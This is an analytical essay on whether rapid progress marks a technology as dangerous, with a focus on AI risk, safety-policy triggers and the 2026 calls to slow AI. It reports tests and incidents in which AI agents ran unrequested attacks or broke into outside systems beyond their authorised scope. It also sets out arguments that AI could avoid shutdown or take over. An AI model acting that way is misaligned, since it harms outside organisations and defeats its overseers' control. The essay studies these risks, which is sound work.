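According to Bostrom, people cannot un-invent things. This is as true of phones as of nuclear weapons, so it doesn't separate dangerous technologies from harmless ones. A narrower test is whether people can stop the worst harm after it begins. A power company can switch off a faulty line, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. A disease that has spread worldwide is almost as hard to stop. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980.

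The capacity to act without human direction is the feature most closely tied to AI. Vold and Harris argue that people never had to keep control of a technology with its own goals until they began building intelligent systems. People can also turn AI into a weapon, but the same is true of many other technologies.

Vold and Harris set out the argument about control in steps. Someone could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. A system can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are, so its goals may conflict with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, which could bring it into conflict with people. The conclusion is only that such AI systems are possible. Vold and Harris consider the risk very unlikely, because it depends on assumptions about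 what such a system would want and what it could do in the physical world.

Early versions of this argument relied on an AI system that rapidly redesigned itself. Vold and Harris note that in more recent versions, AI could gain a decisive advantage in other ways. A loss of control might therefore be possible without an explosive increase in intelligence, although people would have longer to notice it coming.

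### Six technologies compared

The scores below are judgements about the worst plausible use of each technology.

| Technology | Destructive scale | Copies itself | Easy to obtain | Attack has the advantage | Harm is hard to reverse | Acts without direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
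| Electricity | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Solar power | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The internet | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| AI | Disputed | Partly | Disputed | Disputed | Partly | Yes |

The features work together, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. Solar panels are easy to obtain, but this is harmless because nobody could destroy a city with one. Destructive scale comes closest to being necessary for a technology to be dangerous. The other features affect how likely people are to suffer the harm and how hard it is to stop.

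The scores for nuclear weapons depend on the standard. They clearly meet Bostrom's threshold, but their potential to cause an existential catastrophe is less certain. Vold and Harris report that experts consider human extinction from nuclear war unlikely, because the explosions would not reach everyone. Ruined land and shortages of essential resources would be a more likely cause of extinction. The "no" under independent action is also open to question. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to launch a counterstrike if an attack killed its leaders, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

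No engineered pathogen has ever caused a pandemic on the scale in the table, so that score relies on natural diseases and laboratory results. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus had made it deadly even to some vaccinated mice. A pathogen scores "partly" on independent action because it spreads and evolves without instructions but cannot plan.

Electricity is hard to give up because hospitals and water systems depend on it. That dependence means losing electricity would be dangerous, which is different from electricity causing harm that nobody can stop. The internet involves some of both problems, because people depend on it and nobody can recall a stolen file once thousands have copied it.

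The larger problem is that people chose these features with the known cases in mind. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 patterns of answers, and the table has only six technologies, so we should expect some rule to separate the dangerous ones from the rest, just as "involves uranium or DNA" would.

Technologies outside the table provide a better test. Chlorofluorocarbons had destructive scale, and their harm is slow to reverse. But they don't copy themselves or act alone, and the balance between attack and defence hardly applies to them. They were dangerous because so many people had an ordinary reason to use them, which is not one of the six features. Adding it would make the list fit one more known case without showing that the list can predict new ones. Recombinant DNA would have scored highly in 1974. The epidemic that scientists feared did not happen, though the field may still prove dangerous.

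Bostrom suggests that the balls in the urn might have textures that hint at their colours, so that people could sometimes recognise a dangerous invention before drawing it. But he says nobody has yet drawn a black ball, so the link between these features and the destruction of a civilisation is inferred from how the features work and cannot be checked against a past case.

### Current evidence about AI

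The strongest evidence about AI concerns computer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that results on its cyber tasks had risen above the earlier trend. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the next level down, about seven months earlier.

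These results measure skill at attacking, not the balance between attack and defence. A model that can find flaws in software can also find them for the people who maintain it. Which side gains the advantage will depend on whether defenders get such models early and how quickly they install fixes. OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities, so a model can be skilled at attacking without being fully available to everyone.

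Tests and real incidents show that some AI systems take consequential actions without being told to. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes an experiment by the institute with a version of Astra whose cyber safeguards were off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated environment, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authorised scope and broke into the systems of outside organisations. This evidence does not show that an AI system could keep control of anything against determined opposition.

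The evidence on biology is weaker. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Help for well-resourced groups also differs from the wide access that Bostrom fears most.

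A randomised trial tested access more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

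This suggests that good instructions were not enough to replace practical skill. But only about nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The models dated from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. The trial is good evidence that those models did not make novices dangerous, but much weaker evidence about newer ones.

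AI has the remaining features only in part. Anyone with a copy of a model can make another, but each copy needs suitable computers to run. The Slammer worm, by comparison, was 376 bytes long and ran on ordinary machines. A company can withdraw a model it keeps on its own computers, but not one it has released for download.

### The sceptic's answer

A sceptic can reply that the argument is still speculative, but now about the other features in the table instead of speed. The three entries marked "disputed" for AI are the ones that would make it resemble a weapon of mass destruction. Destructive scale matters most but has the least direct evidence. Self-replicating nanomachines would also have had nearly every feature in the table, but nobody built them.

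Vold and Harris accept part of this. They say that arguments about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened must be theoretical, because there is no record to study, and that estimates of when or how it might happen are subjective. They still think it is worth separating plausible scenarios from science fiction.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), gives reasons to expect poor evidence even if the danger is real. A path to disaster that a person can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. A convincing description might also lead people to prevent the disaster, and those who could write one may prefer not to publish it. These are fair explanations for the missing details, but they would apply equally if the danger did not exist, so they are not evidence that it does.

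Nielsen contrasts AI with the nuclear case, in which Einstein and Szilard could tell Roosevelt which materials might undergo fission and why. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he compares the present debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI) with early research on climate change. In the early twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about warming because they used different simple models. Better models began to appear in the 1950s. A speculative warning can therefore turn out to be right, but someone in 1910 would still have had good reason to be unsure.

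The sceptic's answer is therefore stronger against confident predictions of catastrophe than against the claim that AI differs from solar power. People have measured AI breaking into computer networks and have proposed ways, if only sketchy ones, that it could kill a billion people, but nobody has done either for solar panels.

### Power and access as the root of the danger

Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger is that very advanced AI would give power to whoever directs it and make other dangerous technologies easier to build. Neither speed nor AI escaping human control is fundamental in this account. An obedient system could be just as destructive if it obeyed a group that wanted mass death.

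Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders worked to bring about an apocalypse and had programmes for chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people but had limited success. Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence they lacked.

Restrictions on individual models may not prevent this. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars someone could retrain a freely available model to be far more helpful in making pandemic agents. Nielsen accepts that research to make AI follow its developers' intentions reduces some risks, but argues that it can also increase the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up development.

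He thinks the strongest reply is that people will respond to problems as they arise, by screening orders for genetic material, policing laboratory equipment and using AI for defence. He agrees that this has worked for thousands of innovations and will keep working for a time, but he doubts whether institutions can keep up with AI. In a later postscript he raises another difficulty for his view. If someone in 5000 BC had heard that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power, they would have expected ruin, but laws and governments improved as well.

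Nielsen probably goes too far when he says that it doesn't matter whether people control the systems. Most people do not want to destroy civilisation, and few of those who do are competent. If people keep control, the danger comes mainly from that small group and from powerful rivals. If AI systems have harmful goals of their own, even a careful and well-meaning user could cause a disaster. Both dangers depend on how powerful the systems are, but far more users could set off the second.

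Nielsen also accepts the over-generalisation objection more fully than most people who worry about AI. He agrees with sceptics that his concern applies to science and technology in general, including discoveries that people might make without AI, and he takes this as a reason to worry about more technologies. But he wrote in 2024 that without superintelligence on the horizon he would probably leave the problem to future generations. He considers it urgent because AI may bring dangerous discoveries forward and create problems faster than people can solve them. He thinks there is a danger because of power and access, and speed is much of the reason he thinks people should work on it now.

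### What speed adds

A technology's speed is much weaker evidence of whether it is dangerous once people know its other features, just as a cough matters less after a scan has shown clear lungs. Given what else is known about solar power, its rapid growth is no reason to fear it, and a lethal pathogen is dangerous even though biology improves slowly.

When a technology has dangerous features, speed affects how long people remain exposed. Suppose an attack becomes possible ten years before a good defence, and each year in between carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%. If AI brings the attack forward by five years but doesn't speed up the defence, the gap becomes 15 years and the risk rises to 26%. If AI also speeds up the defence enough to cut the gap to five years, the risk falls to about 10%.

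Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because the order in which they arrive can matter even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible. He also points out that a dangerous technology may at first need special equipment and expertise. For a few years, laboratories could screen the small number of people able to use it while others prepared a defence, but rapid diffusion would shorten that period.

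Speed can also create some of the features in the table. An attacker who finishes in seconds has an advantage over a defender who needs an hour to respond. Damage is harder to reverse in a tightly coupled system, where one failure quickly causes others. So scoring a technology on attack and irreversibility sometimes requires considering its speed.

The mathematician John von Neumann thought that the power of technology and the speed of progress both contributed to the danger. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, he wrote that the danger of technological power is intrinsic, but he also blamed the crisis of his time on "the rapidity of progress". He argued that people had once absorbed new powers by spreading their activities over a larger area. Technologies that affected the whole Earth left no room to spread further, so people would have to adjust more quickly. In his account, speed became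 a serious problem only when technology reached a certain scale.

### Concern about AI without rapid progress

The clearest test of whether worry about AI depends on speed is whether slow progress could also end in catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to look after people's interests. If AI gradually takes over these roles, that reason weakens, and people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power.

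Kulveit and colleagues connect their argument to earlier work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested in 2019 that machine learning would help people get what they can measure instead of what they want, and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described companies that automate their internal work and prefer to deal with other automated companies because both make business faster. In their scenario, automated industries might eventually sustain an economy without people, which then leads to human extinction.

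Critch and Russell's scenario requires AI to operate faster than people, since that is why companies hand over control, but it does not require AI to improve rapidly.

Slow change leaves time to correct it, but this would help only if people acted early, while they still had enough influence to pass laws. Voters who saw their influence shrinking could, for example, tax automated companies or reserve some decisions for people. In the growth model, a harm that doubles every ten years grows fourfold during a 20-year response. If people's loss of influence stretches the response to 40 years, the harm grows 16-fold.

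Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes a catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms slowly weaken society until it can no longer recover from a sudden shock it would once have survived.

She sets her example in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then AI-driven attacks shut down power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, people no longer believe official information, and governments are too divided to work together. Riots and regional wars follow. None of the earlier harms could have ended civilisation on its own, but together they make the collapse that follows the blackouts irreversible.

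This scenario depends partly on speed. Kasirzadeh describes AI spreading through the economy too quickly for workers to retrain, and fast trading systems making markets less stable. If the same harms were spread over 100 years, society might have time to recover between them.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or permanent decline. She says the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Connection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example because trade and travel recovered within a few years.

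One objection is that such a complicated process is impossible to predict. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should monitor critical thresholds and simulate how harms interact. This would be useful, but she leaves setting those thresholds to later work. Until someone sets them, it is hard to tell a society approaching collapse from one with many serious but separate problems.

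*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both slow scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations, international trade and heavy investment. If AI damaged the economies and governments that keep these running, its progress might stop before people lost control for good. The damage could still be terrible, but people might be able to rebuild. This objection is more convincing against Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which the economy breaks down, than against gradual disempowerment, in which the economy could keep growing while people matter less and less to it.

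## Using speed as a warning sign in policy

AI developers' safety policies set out in advance what evidence should lead to stricter safeguards, including evidence of what a model can do and how fast AI is improving.

### Capability triggers and rate triggers

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, which GPT-6 Astra reached in 2026, is a capability trigger. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The definition doesn't include speed, so a model with either capability would be Critical whether it took one year or 20 to develop.

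Anthropic's policy also has a trigger based on speed, called "dramatic acceleration", which is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development that is attributable to AI. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a higher threshold for AI that improves itself. One way to reach the Critical level in that category was for AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

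A capability trigger works only if somebody has guessed which ability will be dangerous and has a test for it. A rate trigger can catch dangers that nobody has listed, but it can also go off when there is no danger. A rule that applied to any technology whose pace of progress doubled would have flagged DNA sequencing in 2008, when costs fell as much in one year as they would normally have fallen in seven. Anthropic's trigger is narrower because it counts only acceleration caused by AI. Progress in phones or solar panels could not set it off at any speed, because those technologies have contributed little to the design of their successors.

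The rate of change is probably most useful for deciding how early a capability trigger should go off. If a response takes 12 months and a dangerous ability, measured on an agreed scale, doubles every six, developers would need to start responding when models had a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every three months, they would need to start at a sixteenth. If progress sped up, a threshold that gave enough warning in 2024 could be too high in 2026, even if nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

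### How Anthropic and METR measured the rate

Anthropic has its own version of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. METR estimated acceleration by comparing how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Anthropic has also published estimates in system cards, the documents developers release with new models. The figures below come from Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the system cards, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

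| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, public version | Less than 2 times |
| One indicator in the private version, as METR calculated it | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| METR's range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
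| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Nearly all of these figures are close enough to two that small choices determine whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version the company put its central estimate just below two and added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

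Applying the threshold also requires an estimate of how much of the acceleration AI has caused, which METR tentatively put at about 80%. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, and Anthropic would still be below the threshold. But METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were three times the earlier one, and the same calculation would then give 2.6. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

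*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives two possible explanations for the low estimate of 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would make the company's later gains look too large. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case Anthropic's scores could be more reliable.

The choice of scale can matter even more. Suppose that models' time horizons rise from one hour to four in one year and from four hours to 64 in the next. Progress has accelerated twofold if measured in doublings (from two a year to four), but twentyfold if measured in hours added (from three a year to 60). A threshold of twofold acceleration therefore means little until a developer specifies the scale.

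Surveys of staff are an even weaker basis. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get.

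Outsiders are poorly placed to settle any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that even the evidence Anthropic redacted often had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. A rate trigger is also inherently slow, because nobody can tell that a doubling has been sustained until it has lasted several months. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities as soon as it finishes training.

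### What role speed played in the 2026 calls to slow AI

Dario Amodei's version of the argument became narrower during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The comparison describes Marchant's pacing problem, which would apply to any technology that moved faster than legislatures.

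The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison later put the number at 1,324. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the Anthropic co-founders Amodei and Jack Clark. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, but wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

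The letter's signatories want the option of slowing AI development because it is moving fast, but they did not claim that everything fast is dangerous. Their reasoning would apply to any technology with emerging risks and slow oversight. Such an option would have been sensible for chlorofluorocarbons and perhaps harmless for mobile phones, since an unused option is a fairly small burden. On this view, a government is needed because laboratories compete. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

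"Pacing" can also mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, as in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. This kind of pacing uses a capability trigger instead of limiting a rate.

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its next generation. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

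Neither reason applies to phones or solar power, because the first requires a technology that speeds up its own development and the second requires one that acts against its users' intentions. Speed links the two reasons because it determines how soon the faults Amodei has seen will occur in a system able to do great harm. But he has also put the point more loosely, calling exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). Taken alone, that statement is open to the over-generalisation objection, since mobile phone subscriptions also grew exponentially for two decades.

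The same month, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, published a paper that Exame reported under the title *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). By the middle of 2028, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate research projects that take months. These extrapolations use the speed of progress to forecast when AI will reach a particular ability. The same method would suit any technology with a steady trend, but the date is important because this trend, unlike most, could lead to machines that can do research.

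### The replies, and a speed limit

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. His example shows that a company can delay one product without a common rule. It gives less reason to think a company would delay if it expected a rival to release first, which was the signatories' worry.

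President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Trump did not dispute that AI is moving fast, and his reply shares that premise with the calls to slow down. If rapid progress turns a short lead into a large advantage, it is a reason to fear losing the race as well as the race itself, so better evidence of AI's speed would be unlikely to change Trump's mind.

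In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. He called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that safety research is exempt and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on its security and alignment.

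A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations. Suppose one model takes 180 days to build its successor and each later model takes half as long as the one before. With no wait, every later generation would arrive within 360 days. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each helped to build the next, a 60-day wait would probably have slowed the company this year, and a 14-day wait would have slowed it much less.

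The rule would not require measuring the rate, so it avoids the problems with Anthropic's threshold. It would still need definitions of a frontier model and safety research, and someone to enforce both. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would do it. Freedom Bunker also notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Others thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, however slowly anyone builds it.

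### What economic models say about speed

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. The new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but nobody knows at first whether it will cause serious damage. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

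The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Surprisingly, if the damage is proportional to how productive the technology is, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it *more slowly*. The technology goes on improving whether or not people use it, so a society that waits a year loses that year's benefits but can still have the improved version later. If it adopts too early, it may be stuck with damage that grows as the technology becomes more productive.

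The second effect can be large. Suppose that permanent damage starts at $1 billion a year and that people discount the future at 5% a year. The total present value of the damage is about $33 billion if it grows by 2% a year and $100 billion if it grows by 4%. The benefit lost by waiting through the first year is about the same in both cases.

The result holds only if there is some chance of irreversible disaster. Without that chance, society should adopt a better technology immediately, however fast it improves. The model therefore shows how speed worsens an existing hazard, and it gives no reason to have delayed solar panels. The result also depends on how people learn about harms. In the basic model they learn by waiting, but the economist Joshua Gans pointed out in 2024 that people may discover some harms only by using a technology. That generally favours faster adoption, especially if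 people can reverse it.

A regulator may not know which kind of learning matters more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds and finds that an adaptive cap on how fast a technology can scale up gives the best worst-case guarantee. This case for a speed limit is based on the regulator's ignorance and does not require fast technologies to be more dangerous than slow ones.

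Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell view speed more favourably in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on a society's level of technology and on how much it gives up for safety. Faster growth can raise the yearly risk in the short run, but it typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

A society that develops faster spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. If a stage carries a 1% risk each year and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 39%. Getting through it in 25 years reduces the total to about 22%. As people get richer, they also spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, and faster growth brings the safer period forward.

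Moving faster through a dangerous stage increases total risk only if the yearly risk grows by a larger factor than the pace. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, because the stage lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the total doubles. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that acceleration can increase total risk when it creates danger directly or when policy is bad enough.

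The speed argument is mostly about those exceptions. The policymaker in their basic model chooses the right level of safety at every moment, so there is no delay in noticing a problem or passing a law. With long delays, faster growth could take a society into a dangerous stage before it had prepared. The model fits risks that people have to live through, such as decades of nuclear stand-off, better than a single dangerous step like giving up control of AI, because hurrying does not shorten a risk that people take only once.

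### Weighing false alarms against misses

A warning sign can be worth acting on even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that precautions against a dangerous technology cost one unit, a catastrophe would cost 100, and the precautions halve its probability. They are worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%, because halving a 2% chance of losing 100 units saves one unit on average.

In the earlier example with a likelihood ratio of 5, about 5% of fast technologies were dangerous, so precautions against every fast technology would be worthwhile even though 19 in 20 would be false alarms. The real evidence is weaker. AI Impacts' sample gives a ratio of 2.2, so with the same base rate of 1%, the probability that a fast technology is dangerous is about 2.2%, barely enough to justify precautions. Adding leaded petrol, CFCs and fossil fuels to the sample lowers the ratio to 1.1 and the probability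 to 1.1%, which is not enough.

The stakes matter more than these small differences. If the catastrophe caused 100,000 units of harm, precautions would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.002%. Almost every technology, fast or slow, would then justify precautions, so speed would not help anyone choose between them. Speed is most useful as a warning sign when the stakes are large enough to justify precautions against some technologies but too small to justify them against all.

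### Nuclear power as a disputed false alarm

False alarms can also lead to deaths. Nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that people restricted too much. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels.

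Germany provides a more direct test, because it closed about half its nuclear capacity soon after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal power and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They calculated that the closures could seem worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents.

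It is less clear that excessive caution explains why nuclear power stopped growing in the United States. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Many of these cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. In a 2020 study of construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. They attributed only part of the rising cost of containment buildings to safety rules.

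The good safety record may also result partly from the rules. Chernobyl's reactors had an unstable design and no Western-style containment building, and the 1986 accident spread radioactive material across Europe. Deaths per unit of electricity also don't measure the spread of nuclear weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

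The German closures look like a damaging mistake, but they don't show that early caution about nuclear power was also a mistake. People feared radiation, accidents and bombs, not the speed of the change. France went from generating less than a tenth of its electricity from nuclear power in the mid-1970s to about three quarters by 1990, one of the fastest changes in any country's energy supply, yet the public there worried less than in Germany. The case is therefore better evidence of the harm a false alarm can do than of how often speed causes one.

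### Slowing some technologies and speeding up others

Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones goes back to 2002, when he called it differential technological development. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 as differential technology development. They distinguished between protective technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it. For engineered pandemics, these might be better screening of DNA orders, faster vaccines, and research methods that do not need dangerous viruses.

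Slowing all research equally can make matters worse. Suppose a new means of attack will arrive in five years and a defence in eight, leaving people exposed for three years. If all research went at half the pace, the attack would arrive in ten years and the defence in 16, leaving people exposed for six. If only research on the attack went at half the pace, the defence would arrive two years before the attack.

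Someone following this policy has to know what each technology does, and its speed doesn't show that. The messenger RNA methods behind the Covid-19 vaccines advanced very fast in 2020 and were protective. A warning based on speed would have flagged them as well as the virus. Anthropic's waiting period accounts for this by exempting safety research, but someone then has to sort research by its purpose.

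Sorting protective work from dangerous work is hardest when the same work is both. A program that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it and the people who attack it. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, as Nielsen warned. Delay can also fail if only careful developers accept it. Differential development is still a better aim than a uniform slowdown, but its success depends on forecasting how technologies will affect one another, which Cowen thinks nobody can do.

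### Hanson's case for waiting

If such forecasts are unreliable, people could wait until the problems are concrete, as Robin Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on Overcoming Bias. He expects AI to develop like energy or transport, with many competing suppliers, similar prices and gradual improvement. He thinks customers would notice most failures and replace the system responsible. A taxi firm, for example, would quickly find out if its scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers. He would rely on legal liability and insurance for accidents that hurt bystanders.

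Hanson argues for delay partly because people have usually needed detailed knowledge of how a system works in order to control it, and nobody can have that knowledge long before the system exists. He also points out that a sum invested at 5% a year would more than quadruple in 30 years, so a society that saved now could afford far more research once it knew what to study. Early work on control would be especially valuable only if AI advanced in unusually large leaps, which he thinks the history of innovation makes unlikely.

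As in his other essays, Hanson treats the fear that AI will destabilise institutions and values as a fear of change in general. He concludes that people who hold it should try to slow all major change instead of concentrating on AI.

Waiting works well when the first failures are small and people can respond before much larger ones follow. Competition and customers would have handled most problems with phones, for example. Insurance is less convincing for a disaster that would bankrupt every insurer or leave nobody to claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that AI companies should stay liable for the harm they do and that liability alone is not enough. The argument for waiting also fails if progress is gradual but still fast compared with the time people need to respond. Invested money grows while people wait, but it cannot later replace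 the years needed to run an experiment or negotiate a treaty.

Hanson advised waiting for concrete problems at a time when no AI system seemed to him remotely inclined to mount a coup. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He believes that has changed, and that studying current models for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Hanson's advice is compatible with acting now if the agents that broke into Hugging Face are an early form of the problem. But if they are a poor guide to more capable systems, researchers could spend the extra time on the wrong faults.
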